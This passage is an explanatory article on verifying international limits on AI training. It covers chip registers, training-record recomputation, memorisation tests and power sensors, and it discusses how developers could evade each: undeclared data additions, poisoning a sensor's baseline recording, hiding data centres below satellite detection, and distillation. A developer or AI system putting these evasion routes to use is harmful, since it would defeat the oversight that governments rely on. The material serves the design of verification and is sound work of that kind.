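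Other rules share this problem with compute thresholds. China's draft would ban exports of models trained on "core data", but an official can't reliably tell from the weights whether a developer used such data. A ban on models trained with smuggled chips would be just as hard to apply. But some rules don't depend on how a model was trained. Anyone can apply China's test of 2 trillion parameters by counting the parameters in a file. Commerce's June order named two models, so an official could check a suspect file by comparing it with the originals.

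A capability threshold also wouldn't depend on a model's training history. A government could control any model that writes a working exploit in, say, one of 50 attempts, however the developer trained it. But failing the test doesn't prove that a model is harmless. The result also depends on the tools and prompts, so a file that was legal to export in March might cross the threshold in September because someone wrote better tools for it. And a developer can plan how many operations it will use to train a model, but it can't be sure what the model will be able to do until after training, when the dangerous file already exists.

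### Four steps from a chip to a training record

Shavit proposes a way for governments to check that large training runs follow agreed rules, including runs in rival countries. Shavit assumes that developers would cheat if they expected to get away with it.

The inspectors begin by counting chips. An international body registers each AI chip when it leaves the factory and records every later owner. This is feasible because few factories can make sufficiently advanced chips. In 2023, there were fewer than two dozen worldwide. Without a register, a developer could show inspectors one set of chips and train on another.

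Next, the chips log their activity. A large model doesn't fit on one chip, so each chip holds a piece of the weights. At random moments, built-in software briefly pauses the chip, copies its piece to the developer's own storage and records a hash of the copy. A hash is a short code calculated from a file. Changing a single bit of the file changes the code completely, and nobody can reconstruct the file from the code. Inspectors can therefore collect the hash without seeing any weights, and the developer can't substitute a different file later. The random timing stops the developer from loading harmless weights just before each snapshot.

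The developer then has to explain each snapshot with a training record. The record contains the settings, the training data in order, and checkpoints, which are full copies of the weights saved during training. At first the developer hands over only hashes of these, so its data and methods stay secret.

Finally, the inspectors recompute samples. Repeating the whole run would cost as much as the original, so they pick pairs of neighbouring checkpoints instead. They start from the earlier one, train on the data listed for that stretch, and compare the result W′ with the later checkpoint W. Because of rounding differences between chips, the two only have to be close:

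‖W′ − W‖ < ε

Both sides would do this on a small group of computers that they trust, with no outside connection. If the record is genuine, it contains the number of training tokens, which an inspector with only the weights file lacks.

### How many chips would inspectors have to check?

An owner with unlimited physical access can probably defeat a chip's logging, so inspectors have to examine some chips by hand for tampering. If a share q of the chips holds evidence of a forbidden run, n random inspections will all miss it with a probability of (1 − q)ⁿ. For a 90% chance of finding it, they need

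n = ln(0.1) / ln(1 − q)

One of Shavit's examples is a run of 1.27 × 10²⁶ operations, which would occupy about 4,030 of Nvidia's H100 chips for a year. If their owner has 100,000 chips in total and each logs a snapshot every ten days on average, about 95% of the chips in the run will log at least one in a month. That makes q about 3.8% and n about 60 inspections a year. A run the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, is 400 times smaller and would require about 24,300 inspections a year.

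Shavit estimated that 232 inspectors, each checking 1,000 chips a year, could monitor 10 million chips worldwide for training runs of 10²⁵ operations. For comparison, the International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 inspectors in 2021. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites Epoch AI figures showing that there are now about 20.2 million frontier AI chips. The number of inspectors needed rises with the number of chips and falls with the size of the run, so on the same assumptions about 47 inspectors could monitor today's chips for runs of 10²⁶ operations.

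That is a surprisingly small bureaucracy, but it would inspect only registered chips. A snapshot from the first 10²⁶ operations also does not prove a violation, because the developer might have stopped there. Shavit's calculation therefore guarantees detection only for runs that reach twice the limit. Inspectors who want to catch a run before it crosses the limit can set a lower target and keep sampling.

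Shavit presents this as a design with open problems. Many chips already in use lack the necessary security features, and some AI chips run climate models or other non-AI work. The proposal also does not cover copied weights, because people could copy them after a forbidden training run without being detected.

### Can a developer fake the record?

The idea of recomputing samples comes from *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), which was about proving who had trained a model. It assumed an opponent trying to forge a record for less than the cost of honest training. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) showed that such forgeries were still possible. A state breaking an agreement would be a harder opponent, because it knows how the real run went and might be willing to spend twice the cost of training on a convincing fake.

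Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, developed cheaper checks for this case. One uses the fact that a model predicts a text unusually well just after training on it, and then partly forgets it. For a text d and a checkpoint W, they measure

M(d, W) = (average error on unseen texts) − (error on d)

If the training record is accurate, M is highest on average at the first checkpoint after the model trains on the text. Inspectors can look for this pattern using 1% of the data and about 1.3% of the compute used for the original training, or 1.3 × 10²⁴ operations for a run of 10²⁶.

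Another safeguard requires the developer to generate both the random starting weights and the order of the data from a hash of the whole dataset, so the developer can't choose either freely. If the developer later swaps one document in the record, the required order changes completely and no longer matches the checkpoints.

They tried these defences against four kinds of cheating:

- **Gluing.** The developer joins the start of an innocent run to the end of a forbidden one. The weights jump at the join, and the later checkpoints show no memory of the earlier data.
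- **Interpolation.** It invents checkpoints in between to smooth out the jump. These fail the memorisation test because no training produced them.
- **Omission.** It lists data that it didn't use. The memorisation test picked up even small omissions.
- **Addition.** It trains on extra data that it doesn't list. The memorisation test misses this, since the inspector doesn't know which texts to try. Retraining the affected stretch reveals it.

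Adding undeclared data matters most for arms control, because a developer would leave any data it wanted to hide off the list. If it put secret data into 10% of the stretches of training, an inspector who retrained 22 at random would have a 90% chance of hitting at least one. The chance would fall to about 2% if only one stretch in 1,000 contained secret data. A large addition makes the weights change by a suspicious amount, so the inspector knows where to look. Choi and colleagues concede that a modest addition in a few places would escape detection.

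The experiments also used small models, mostly one with 124 million parameters, and the largest had a billion. A bigger gap is that the method doesn't work for reinforcement learning, because the training data don't exist when the run begins. This matters because developers now put so much compute into reinforcement learning.

Newer checks use fewer resources but don't close that gap. *OVIG* (2026) compares gradients, the adjustments that training makes to the weights, and allows for harmless numerical differences. Cryptographic proofs could give much stronger guarantees, but the same paper describes them as still resource-intensive for routine training of large models.

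### What exists in 2026

Checking a training record only deals with runs that the developer admits to. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the problem into declared and undeclared uses of computing power. For undeclared uses, inspectors must establish that known data centres aren't doing extra work and that nobody has a large hidden one. The paper proposes six layers of checks, each of which could eventually verify compliance by itself:

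| Layer | What it would do | State of development |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Record the chip's work for confidential analysis | Some features are common, but nobody has built the full system |
| Network taps | Copy the data that chips exchange and compare them with the declared work | Designs |
| Analogue sensors | Measure signals such as power use and check that the declared work accounts for them | Laboratory experiments |
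| Whistleblower programmes | Encourage staff to report violations | Precedents exist; no new technology needed |
| Interviews | Look for inconsistencies in what staff tell inspectors | Precedents exist; no new technology needed |
| National intelligence | Use agents, hacking and intercepted signals | In use, but other countries can't easily check the findings |

Baker and colleagues expect that, until researchers make substantial progress, cheats could get around the chip, tap and sensor layers. They say it is unclear how effective the other three layers would be. Whistleblower programmes depend on how many people take part in a violation and how loyal they are, and interviews depend on whether those people can lie without getting caught.

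Sensors have advanced the most since then. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a probe to the power supply of a single Nvidia H200 chip and recorded the current for 23.4 hours. A detection program learned the current patterns of the chip's declared work (running a model or sitting idle) and flagged anything else. It flagged at least 99.9% of five-second stretches that contained training, including training disguised in five different ways. When training alternated with ordinary use, it detected all 188 training episodes, usually within three seconds.

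That is better than the results of two other experiments from 2026 that Kimpson describes. In those, a program learned from examples to recognise training and reached 97% and 98% accuracy, but detection fell as low as 43% when training was disguised in a way the examples did not include.

Kimpson also found a serious weakness. The method needs a clean recording of the declared work, and the chip's owner could secretly train during it. Adding 18 stretches of training to the 340 used to set the alarm made the monitor miss one kind of hidden training completely, with no extra false alarms to warn the inspector. Inspectors would therefore need another way to know what the chip was doing during the recording.

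False alarms would be another problem at scale. The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, a data centre with 10,000 chips would produce more than 1,100 an hour. A real training run would probably set off many sensors at once, so inspectors could ignore isolated alarms, but nobody has tested this on a full data centre.

David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, concludes that the tools aren't ready and that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down. The author acknowledges not being an expert, but the conclusion is consistent with what Baker and colleagues wrote a year earlier. Governments may still have reasons to fund the tools' development. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, argue that verification could let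 the two countries cooperate on more of the risks they share.

### Finding the chips nobody declared

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for verifying AI agreements. They concluded that if dangerous models needed less and less compute, the search for hidden data centres would fail first, because small ones look like ordinary buildings.

Satellites reliably find sites that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. At 40% of their peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second each, those chips would take about 290 days to perform 10²⁶ operations, the old US threshold. An owner willing to wait that long could therefore hide a training run of that size in a site near the limit of what satellites can find.

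Ownership records are also incomplete. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier chips to a company. It attributes another 1.12 million to China, which leaves 3.36 million with smaller or unknown owners. A covert site with 10,000 chips would need only 0.3% of those. Smuggling makes the records less reliable. *Tracking AI Chips*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, assesses technology that would let regulators verify where a chip is.

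*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines whether a state could secretly train frontier models on the seabed, and whether heat, sound or cameras would reveal it. People may be a better source of information than sensors. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) suggests interviewing everyone a data centre depends on, including its cooling technicians and hardware suppliers. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check compliance with limits on research, some aimed at covert projects.

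### Five cases

Suppose artifact monitoring and activity monitoring both worked about as well as their designers hope. They would still discover different things at different times:

| Case | Artifact monitoring (finished weights) | Activity monitoring (training) |
|---|---|---|
| A declared run | After training, once inspectors get the file. They can confirm its size and identity, but not the compute | During training and afterwards, from snapshots and the training record |
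| A secret run whose weights never move | Nothing, unless someone leaks the file | Before the run ends, if inspectors know about the chips or find the site. Otherwise nothing |
| Stolen weights | When a copy turns up, by comparing it with the original | Nothing at the time of the theft. Perhaps later, if the thief runs the model on monitored chips |
| A distilled model | After training, inspectors can test its abilities, but comparing weights won't reveal the teacher | During the student's training, if the run is large enough to monitor and the record lists the teacher's answers |
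| A run stopped before completion | Nothing, unless the developer keeps an unfinished copy and hands it over | While it is running, or afterwards from snapshots |

Activity monitoring is weakest against theft. If an employee of the California laboratory copies its weights, the laboratory can still pass every inspection, because its training matched what it declared.

The weights from a secret training run may sit on one server for years, leaving inspectors with no file to test. But the run itself needs chips, power and staff, any of which could reveal it. If the developer later sells access to the model, outsiders might also notice a capable system that matches no declared run, though by then the training is over.

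Distillation can evade both weight monitoring and training monitoring. Training an existing model on the 151 million exchanges Alibaba allegedly had with Claude would take about 9 × 10²² operations, less than a third of what GPT-3 took. By Shavit's figures, catching training runs as small as GPT-3's among 10 million chips would require inspecting 2.4 million of those chips a year. An inspector could more easily detect the student model's earlier training, but that training might be legal.

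A stopped training run matters because engineers learn from it even if they delete the weights. Enforcement also works best before a run finishes, because inspectors who find a forbidden run halfway through can have it shut down before there is a finished model to steal or publish.

### Which rules suit which monitor?

Artifact monitoring is well suited to rules about who may have a model. It needs only one copy of the model and no help from whoever made or stole it. It also works on models trained before any chip register existed, or in countries that never joined an agreement.

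Testing what a finished model can do has another advantage, which will grow over time. If training methods keep improving at their past rate, the run that produces a given ability will be one-eighth as large in two years. Activity monitors would then have to inspect eight times as many chips to catch it. Smaller runs would not affect a test of the finished model, though such a test has other faults.

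Monitoring weights, though, is a poor substitute for monitoring training when the goal is to verify limits on training. A state that promises not to train models above a certain size has to convince others that no such model exists. Showing them 100 compliant files wouldn't prove that it has no others that break the limit. Searching for a forbidden file is hopeless because a terabyte of weights fits on a pocket-sized drive. A 10-megawatt data centre is much easier to detect, since it uses as much electricity as several thousand homes.

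Anyone monitoring computing activity can at least try to account for all the computing time. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a proposed tamper-proof processor, attached to the AI chip, that would keep a running count of operations and could show that certain work did not take place. Koopmanschap and Barten add that only three companies make the fast memory these chips need, and only one makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. There is no similar bottleneck for model weights once they have leaked.

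Such monitoring would be intrusive, because inspectors would need access to data centres and at least indirect access to training data, which companies guard closely. Showing a developer's training code to a foreign inspector could itself be a release of technical data, and might need an export licence. Hashes and a jointly trusted set of computers would reduce that problem, which is one reason Shavit's design relies on them.

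Monitoring weights can replace monitoring training when a rule governs possession of a file and defines that file by its identity, size or abilities. It can't when the rule limits training itself or, like 4E091, defines the file by how it was trained. BIS's November 2026 chip rule moves towards monitoring training, but it relies on data centres to vet their customers and doesn't provide for inspecting training records.

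### Tying a training run to a file

A hash could connect the two kinds of monitoring. Suppose inspectors verify the California laboratory's training record and confirm that the run took 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations. The last checkpoint in the record is the finished model, so they enter its hash in a register. A year later, an official finds a weights file in a data centre in Abu Dhabi and calculates its hash. If the hashes match, the official knows how much compute was used to train the model without inspecting anything else. This would have solved the classification problem in 4E091, at least for developers who agreed to the inspection.

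*AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a small-scale working version of the idea. The system runs the training itself, hashes the data and the resulting model, and signs a record of them so that anyone can later check whether a file matches the record. So far it handles models for images and tabular data that are much simpler than a frontier language model.

Any change to a file changes its hash, so an honest developer that quantises a model would have to register the new version as well. A thief could change one weight out of a trillion, which would give the model a new hash without affecting its answers. A match is therefore excellent evidence, but an official can learn very little from a mismatch. For suspicious files, inspectors would have to compare the weights themselves, as Zhu and colleagues do.

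Hosted models need a further check, because the registered weights may not be the ones used to serve customers. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that captures all traffic into and out of a data centre. A separate set of computers could then rerun some of the questions on the registered weights and check that the answers match. The device would also make it harder to send out the results of a secret training run, but it wouldn't directly stop the run, and someone could still carry the weights out on a drive.
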